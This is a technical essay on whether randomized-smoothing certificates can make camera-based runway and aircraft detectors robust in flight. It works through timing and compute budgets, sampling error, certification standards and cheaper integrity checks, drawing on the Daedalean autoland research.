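*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera-based landing system built by the Swiss company Daedalean. The company tested it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in a Cessna 182. The camera delivers six 3000 × 4096-pixel frames a second. A search network looks for runways in the whole frame. The system then enlarges the box around the runway to three times its size, crops the frame to that box and resizes the crop to 128 × 128 pixels. Four small networks each estimate six numbers describing the runway's shape in the crop, and ordinary software converts the combined estimate into the aircraft's position and attitude. The design allows less than 5 milliseconds for a network to process one crop.

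The computer on the test flights was slower than the planned production hardware. With a quad-core Intel processor and an embedded AMD graphics processor, it could run the search network only once every 1.4 seconds. Between runs, the software extrapolated the runway's position in the image. This worked on steady approaches, but on two approaches where the pilot deliberately turned hard, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute these losses to the slow computer and expect faster hardware to make them very unlikely.

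The corner network of Valentin and colleagues processes 30 to 60 crops of 224 × 224 pixels per second on a consumer laptop. The team crops the images first because running the network on full frames of about 3000 × 2000 pixels would take far too much computation.

Smoothing studies report much shorter times per pass, probably because they process many copies together. In 2019, certifying an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a desktop graphics card, or 1.1 milliseconds per copy. Lin and colleagues used the same number of copies to certify 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images on two small devices. One certificate took 91.8 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, an embedded computer with a graphics processor, and 690.9 seconds with a smaller network on a Raspberry Pi 4.

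| Network and input | Processor | Time per pass | 148 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daedalean search network, 3000 × 4096 | embedded AMD graphics processor | up to 1.4 s | up to 3.5 minutes |
| Daedalean shape network, 128 × 128 | design limit | under 5 ms | under 0.74 s |
| Runway corners, 224 × 224 | consumer laptop | 17 to 33 ms | 2.5 to 4.9 s |
| ImageNet classifier, 224 × 224 | desktop graphics card, 2019 | 1.1 ms | 0.16 s |
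| CIFAR-10 classifier, 32 × 32 | Jetson Orin Nano | 0.92 ms | 0.14 s |
| Smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, 32 × 32 | Raspberry Pi 4 | 6.9 ms | 1.0 s |

None of these systems could finish 148 passes in a tenth of a second. The Jetson comes closest, but its images have only 0.25% as many pixels as a 640 × 640 crop.

### A worked time budget

If one pass takes 10 milliseconds and the camera delivers ten frames a second, the detector has time for ten passes before the next frame arrives.

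| Passes per certificate | Time | Distance flown | Height lost on a 3-degree approach | Certificates in 82 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 1.5 s | 104 m | 5 m | 55 |
| 500 | 5 s | 350 m | 18 m | 16 |
| 2,000 | 20 s | 1.4 km | 73 m | 4 |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 70 km | | 0 |

The delay for 148 passes is close to the 1.4-second gap in the Daedalean flight tests. A smoothed detector with this delay could probably track the runway during a steady approach but might lose it in a hard turn.

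A late certificate is still valid, but only for the aircraft's position when the camera took the frame. The flight system has to use other sensors to estimate how far the aircraft has moved since then, and their errors widen the certified bounds. If the measured speed is wrong by 0.5 metres per second, the position error grows by 0.75 metres in 1.5 seconds and by 10 metres in 20 seconds.

The 2019 ImageNet timing gives a rough idea of how large an image can be processed in 10 milliseconds. Computation in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so this table scales the 1.1 milliseconds by pixel count.

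| Input | Time per pass | 148 passes | 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 0.36 ms | 0.05 s | 0.7 s |
| 224 × 224 | 1.1 ms | 0.16 s | 2.2 s |
| 640 × 640 | 9 ms | 1.3 s | 18 s |
| 1024 × 1024 | 23 ms | 3.4 s | 46 s |
| 2448 × 2048 | 110 ms | 16 s | 3.7 minutes |

The assumed 10 milliseconds is therefore about the time a 2019 desktop card takes for one pass over a crop of 640 × 640 pixels. Newer cards are faster, but an embedded processor may not be. A CIFAR-10 classifier similar to the one run on the Jetson Orin Nano took 15 seconds per certificate on the 2019 card, so the Jetson was about six times slower. At that ratio, one pass over the crop would take 55 milliseconds on the Jetson. 148 passes would take about 8 seconds, during which the aircraft would fly 570 metres.

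In the table, only 148 passes on a 128 × 128 crop fit between two frames. A small crop like Daedalean's is therefore the most promising place to start, provided its position comes from navigation data. Daedalean's system instead positions the crop using the search network's output, so an attack could move the crop.

Enlarging a small crop can also shrink the certified radius. If a runway's box is 13 pixels wide, a crop three times as wide must be enlarged by a factor of 3.3 to reach 128 pixels. The simplest method, which repeats each pixel, increases the ℓ2 norm of a change to the original frame by the same factor, so a radius of 0.36 in the enlarged crop is only 0.11 in the original frame. Adding the noise before enlarging the crop keeps the radius in the original frame's units.

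### Searching for other aircraft

An intruder leaves much less time for the computation. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 70 metres per second each close a gap of 2,000 metres in 14 seconds. A 2448 × 2048 frame needs 16 tiles of 640 × 640. Running 148 noisy copies of each tile therefore takes 2,368 passes, or 24 seconds at 10 milliseconds per pass, so the aircraft would meet before the certificate was ready. Even one pass over every tile takes 0.16 seconds, which is longer than the gap between frames.

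The system could save time by running the base detector first and then certifying only the tile where it detects an aircraft. The certificate would be valid because the tile comes from a fixed list and the noise is fresh. Certification would take 1.5 seconds, during which the distance to the aircraft would shrink by about 200 metres. This approach would protect only against false alarms, because an attack that hides the aircraft from the base detector would also keep the system from certifying its tile.

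### Batches, parallel processors and power

A graphics processor takes less time per copy when it handles many copies together, because small jobs leave much of it idle. In the 2019 tests, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, or 1.5 milliseconds per copy, compared with 1.1 milliseconds per copy in a run of 100,000. Once a batch fills the processor, processing time grows in proportion to the number of copies.

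Large frames reach the processor's capacity sooner and need more memory. One noisy copy of a 2448 × 2048 colour frame takes 60 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so 148 copies take 8.9 gigabytes before the network stores any results. The software can process the copies in smaller batches and keep only the coordinates from each, so memory limits the batch size but not the total number of copies.

Splitting the copies among several processors shortens the delay further. As the critical paper *Position* acknowledges, the copies are independent, so the processors hardly need to communicate. In the base case, finishing within a tenth of a second takes 15 processors for 148 copies, 50 for 500, and 200 for 2,000.

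Extra processors don't reduce the energy needed. Assuming each draws 30 watts, one pass uses 0.3 joules. Certifying every frame at ten frames a second would take about 440 watts with 148 copies and 6 kilowatts with 2,000. Certifying one frame a second would take a tenth of that power.

Lower numerical precision could save time and energy. The guarantee holds for any base function, so a network that uses 8-bit arithmetic can be certified, but the test must use the 8-bit version. At σ = 0.25, noisy pixel values often fall outside the range 0 to 1. If the input format clips them, the clipping becomes part of the base function, and the developers should train the network with the same clipping.

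The shortcuts described earlier would not give a certificate for every frame either. Laplace-bridged smoothing took 2.8 seconds per image on the Jetson with the larger network, and its certificates are doubtful.

### Certifying a test set on the ground

On the ground, speed matters much less. Certifying 10,000 test frames with 2,000 copies each takes 20 million passes, or about 56 hours on one processor at 10 milliseconds per pass. Each certificate covers the smoothed detector's output on one of those frames.

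If 95% of the test frames have a certificate, and the frames are independent and resemble those in service, then on about 95% of new frames in flight, no perturbation within the radius could push the exact smoothed output outside its bounds. The certificate depends on how consistently the detector responds to noisy copies of the clean frame, so it holds for any perturbation within the radius that an attacker chooses. But an attacker can wait for a frame without a certificate, so 95% is not the probability that the detector withstands a well-timed attack.

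The claim holds only if the aircraft runs the smoothed detector, because the certificates do not cover the base detector. Adding noise to the frame and running the base detector once would not restore the guarantee. If 92.5% of noisy runs agree with the smoothed detector, a single run gives a different answer 7.5% of the time without any attack, and up to half the time under an attack at the edge of the certified radius.

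### Flying the smoothed detector with few copies

An aircraft could run the smoothed detector with only the ten or so noisy copies of each frame that it has time to process before the next frame. It would get no certificate for the current frame, but its output would usually match that of the detector that passed the ground tests.

Sampling error matters most when an attack has already narrowed the majority in the vote. The table uses a yes-or-no output with 92.5% agreement on the clean frame and a certified radius of 0.36. It assumes the worst base detector that this agreement allows and uses odd numbers of noisy copies to avoid ties.

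| Norm of the attack | Copies that still give the right answer | Right majority with 9 copies | Right majority with 149 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5% | 99.98% | practically always |
| 0.18 | 76% | 96% | practically always |
| 0.30 | 59% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.36 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Nine copies therefore give good protection up to about half the certified radius. On the ground, the developers could certify a larger radius than the aircraft needs, which would leave a margin for sampling error in flight.

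*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* tests smoothing with only 20 noisy copies of each input. The models predict where a car will go from its recent path, and the attacker slightly alters that path. On recordings from German roundabouts, a small attack increased one model's average error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Averaging the predictions from the 20 copies reduced the error under attack to 1.41 metres, and also training the model on noise reduced it to as little as 0.49 metres. Without an attack, these two versions had errors of 0.34 and 0.38 metres, about three times the original model's error.

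The type of noise made a large difference. Adding strong noise to the car's controls instead of its position, without retraining, increased the error under the same attack to 10.6 metres. The experiments are encouraging for small samples, but they use short lists of positions instead of images and test one family of attacks. They do not show how a smoothed runway detector would respond to a different attack.

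### Certifying each frame in flight

Certifying in flight gives the strongest guarantee of the three uses because it applies to the frame the aircraft has just received. With the solver inside the smoothed pipeline, the system could report that the runway is between 272 and 288 metres away, as in the earlier example. As with any median certificate, the range still holds for the original frame if an attack smaller than the radius has altered the received one.

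When the range is too wide, the system can warn the crew or the autopilot. The safety analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues includes cases where the system gives wrong guidance without indicating a failure. Withholding an uncertified position could turn some of these cases into a loss of guidance that the crew knows about. However, an attacker could prevent certification and force the aircraft to abandon repeated approaches, so the aircraft would still need another way to land.

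A practical system might use two processors, one to report a position from ten copies of every frame and the other to certify a single frame every 1.5 seconds. Combining the ten copies from each of 15 consecutive frames would not produce a certificate, since every frame is a different image.

### Predictable timing

Avionics engineers must know the longest time a task can take, because a correct answer that arrives late can still cause a failure. Balduzzi and colleagues make this time easier to determine by giving every part of their system a constant execution time. The search network, for example, takes the same time whether the image contains one runway or several.

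A smoothed detector with a fixed sample count suits this method because its network takes the same time to run on every frame. Early stopping could free time for less urgent work, but it would not let the designer install a slower processor, because the schedule must still allow for the slowest frame.

Graphics processors are hard to certify. Balduzzi and colleagues used one for the flight tests despite possible certification problems, and they did not intend their hardware or software to meet the standards for a finished product. A processor that a regulator would accept may therefore lack the fast batch processing of desktop cards.

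### Fresh noise and repeatable results

A smoothed detector gives slightly different outputs for the same frame because it draws new noise on each run. If a corner's position varies across noisy copies with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, its median over 148 copies has a standard error of about 0.2 pixels. With independent errors in both near corners, the estimated distance varies by about 66 metres at 3,000 metres and 0.6 metres at 280 metres. With 2,000 copies, the variation at those distances falls to 18 metres and less than 0.2 metres. A test that requires an exact match would fail even if the software works correctly.

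Using the same noise patterns on every frame would solve this problem, but an attacker who knew the patterns could exploit them, as described earlier. Optimising a perturbation against all 148 patterns together would take roughly 148 times as much computation as attacking the base detector once.

Recording a seed makes the results repeatable without this weakness. A seed is a number from which software generates a sequence of random values. After the camera takes a frame, the software would draw a new, unpredictable seed and store it with the image. The attacker could not know the noise in advance, but engineers could replay the same calculation after the flight. The Daedalean prototype already recorded its images and internal messages for replay, so a seed would add only a few bytes per frame. The processor would also have to do its arithmetic in the same order each time, since rounding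 can otherwise change the last digits.

### What a certificate could count towards

Balduzzi and colleagues compare the steps for approving machine learning with DO-178C, the standard guidance for aircraft software. Among other evidence, they would require proof that the final network meets its performance guarantees, such as robustness. A certified test set could be part of that evidence. They also call for testing on independent data, first in the training environment and then on the software and hardware that will fly. Certificates computed on a desktop computer on the ground would therefore need to be recomputed on the onboard system.

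A certificate must also support a requirement that relates to a real hazard. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, argue that developers must connect properties such as robustness and accuracy to hazards of the whole aircraft system. For smoothing, a certified radius of 0.36 has safety value only if developers also identify who or what could cause a perturbation below that radius, and how far the position could then shift before the aircraft was in danger.

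Their example is a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to keep the aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assign it design assurance level A, the strictest, which applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic. They warn that existing standards may not be adequate for such systems, and instead base their safety case on three "overarching properties": intent, correctness and innocuity. Broadly, the developers must define the right behaviour, implement it correctly and show that anything extra in the product does no harm.

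A smoothing certificate fits best under correctness, as evidence that the detector meets a stated limit on its response to perturbations, but it cannot show that the limit is the right one. The FAA and NASA are considering the three properties as a basis for another way to approve unconventional software. According to its notice, the study is not FAA policy, so a developer could not assume that the agency would accept such an argument.

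The European regulator, EASA, published its first guidance on machine learning in April 2021. This guidance covered systems that assist a human and used the Daedalean landing system as an example. Valentin and colleagues cite a 2024 EASA concept paper that also covers the next level of automation. They regard their own system as a step towards meeting such guidance, and list wider tests of its uncertainty estimates and fault detection as remaining work.

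Companies have also sought approval for less critical uses. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, the avionics maker Avidyne applied in December 2021 to certify PilotEye, a camera system that uses Daedalean's neural networks to detect other aircraft. Avidyne sought level C, two levels below the strictest.

### Whether certified robustness means security

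*Position* argues that certificates may give users a false sense of security. A certified answer can be wrong, so an attacked image can also have a certificate, which does not reveal the attack. The paper's extreme example is a useless classifier that gives the same answer to every image with a fixed probability of 0.75 and therefore certifies every image.

A defender of smoothing can answer that accuracy tests would immediately expose such a classifier, and that researchers normally count only correct answers when they report certified accuracy. The system also doesn't need to detect an attack smaller than the certified radius, because the attack didn't change the answer.

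This reply fails for larger attacks. In the earlier example of a 10 × 10 pixel aircraft against the sky, an attacker can erase the aircraft with a perturbation of norm 0.78. The result is an ordinary image of empty sky with no trace of the aircraft, and the detector may correctly certify it as empty.

A mistake the detector makes without any attack can also be certified, like the motorway in the earlier example. The Daedalean system made such a mistake during one test flight, when it briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway.

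*Position* also warns that certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommends sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access. In an aircraft, the certificates can stay on board, but someone with a copy of the detector can calculate them, so keeping them private offers only limited protection.

Another objection is that an attacker would probably need to alter the digital image between the camera and the detector to make a precise small change to millions of pixel values. Anyone who can do that can usually replace the whole frame, which no small-norm certificate covers. Smoothing is more relevant if something limits the size of the attacker's changes, but anyone making a safety case would have to explain what imposes that limit.

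*Position* concludes that the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable information a user can act on. This is still useful in a landing system, because the crew or autopilot can treat a missing certificate as a reason not to rely on that frame's position estimate alone, whether the cause is an attack, poor visibility or an unstable detector. Even frames with a certificate need other checks.

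### Integrity checks that need only one pass

Valentin and colleagues check whether the predicted corners fit the runway's known shape. Their network gives an uncertainty for each coordinate. Once the solver has found the aircraft's position and attitude, the system projects the real runway corners back into the image. If the predicted and projected corners differ by more than the uncertainties can explain, the system rejects the result. The method adapts RAIM, a standard check for faulty signals in satellite navigation.

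The check works because the corners supply two more coordinates than the solver needs. If the errors are Gaussian, the squared and scaled mismatch exceeds 13.8 by chance on 0.1% of frames, which would cause about one false alarm every 100 seconds at ten frames a second. The team found that its uncertainties should be about 20% larger. Without this correction, the false alarm rate would be about eight times higher.

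In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. A smoothed detector that made this mistake consistently would have certified it, but the check caught it because no aircraft position could match all four predicted corners. When the team introduced the same error throughout its validation set, the mismatch clearly separated the faulty predictions from normal ones.

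The check takes one forward pass and a small calculation, compared with at least 148 passes for the certificate. But it misses errors that leave the corners consistent with a possible view of the runway. If an attacker moves all four corners to where they would appear from 20 metres further left, the mismatch is zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated pixel errors. Smoothing limits how far a small perturbation can move the corners, whether or not they remain consistent.

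Balduzzi and colleagues use several other checks that take little computation. Ordinary software measures the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness and rejects values outside the tested range. This can catch glare or darkness but not a small-norm attack, which hardly changes these measures. The system also checks the situation against a runway database and a rough position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors. That check could reject the river with two bridges, because the database would show no runway there.

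Disagreement among the four shape networks provides another check. The networks have the same design but start training from different random values, so they often give different answers for an unfamiliar image. However, *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* notes that attacks often transfer between models trained on similar data. An attack could therefore make all four networks agree on the same wrong answer.
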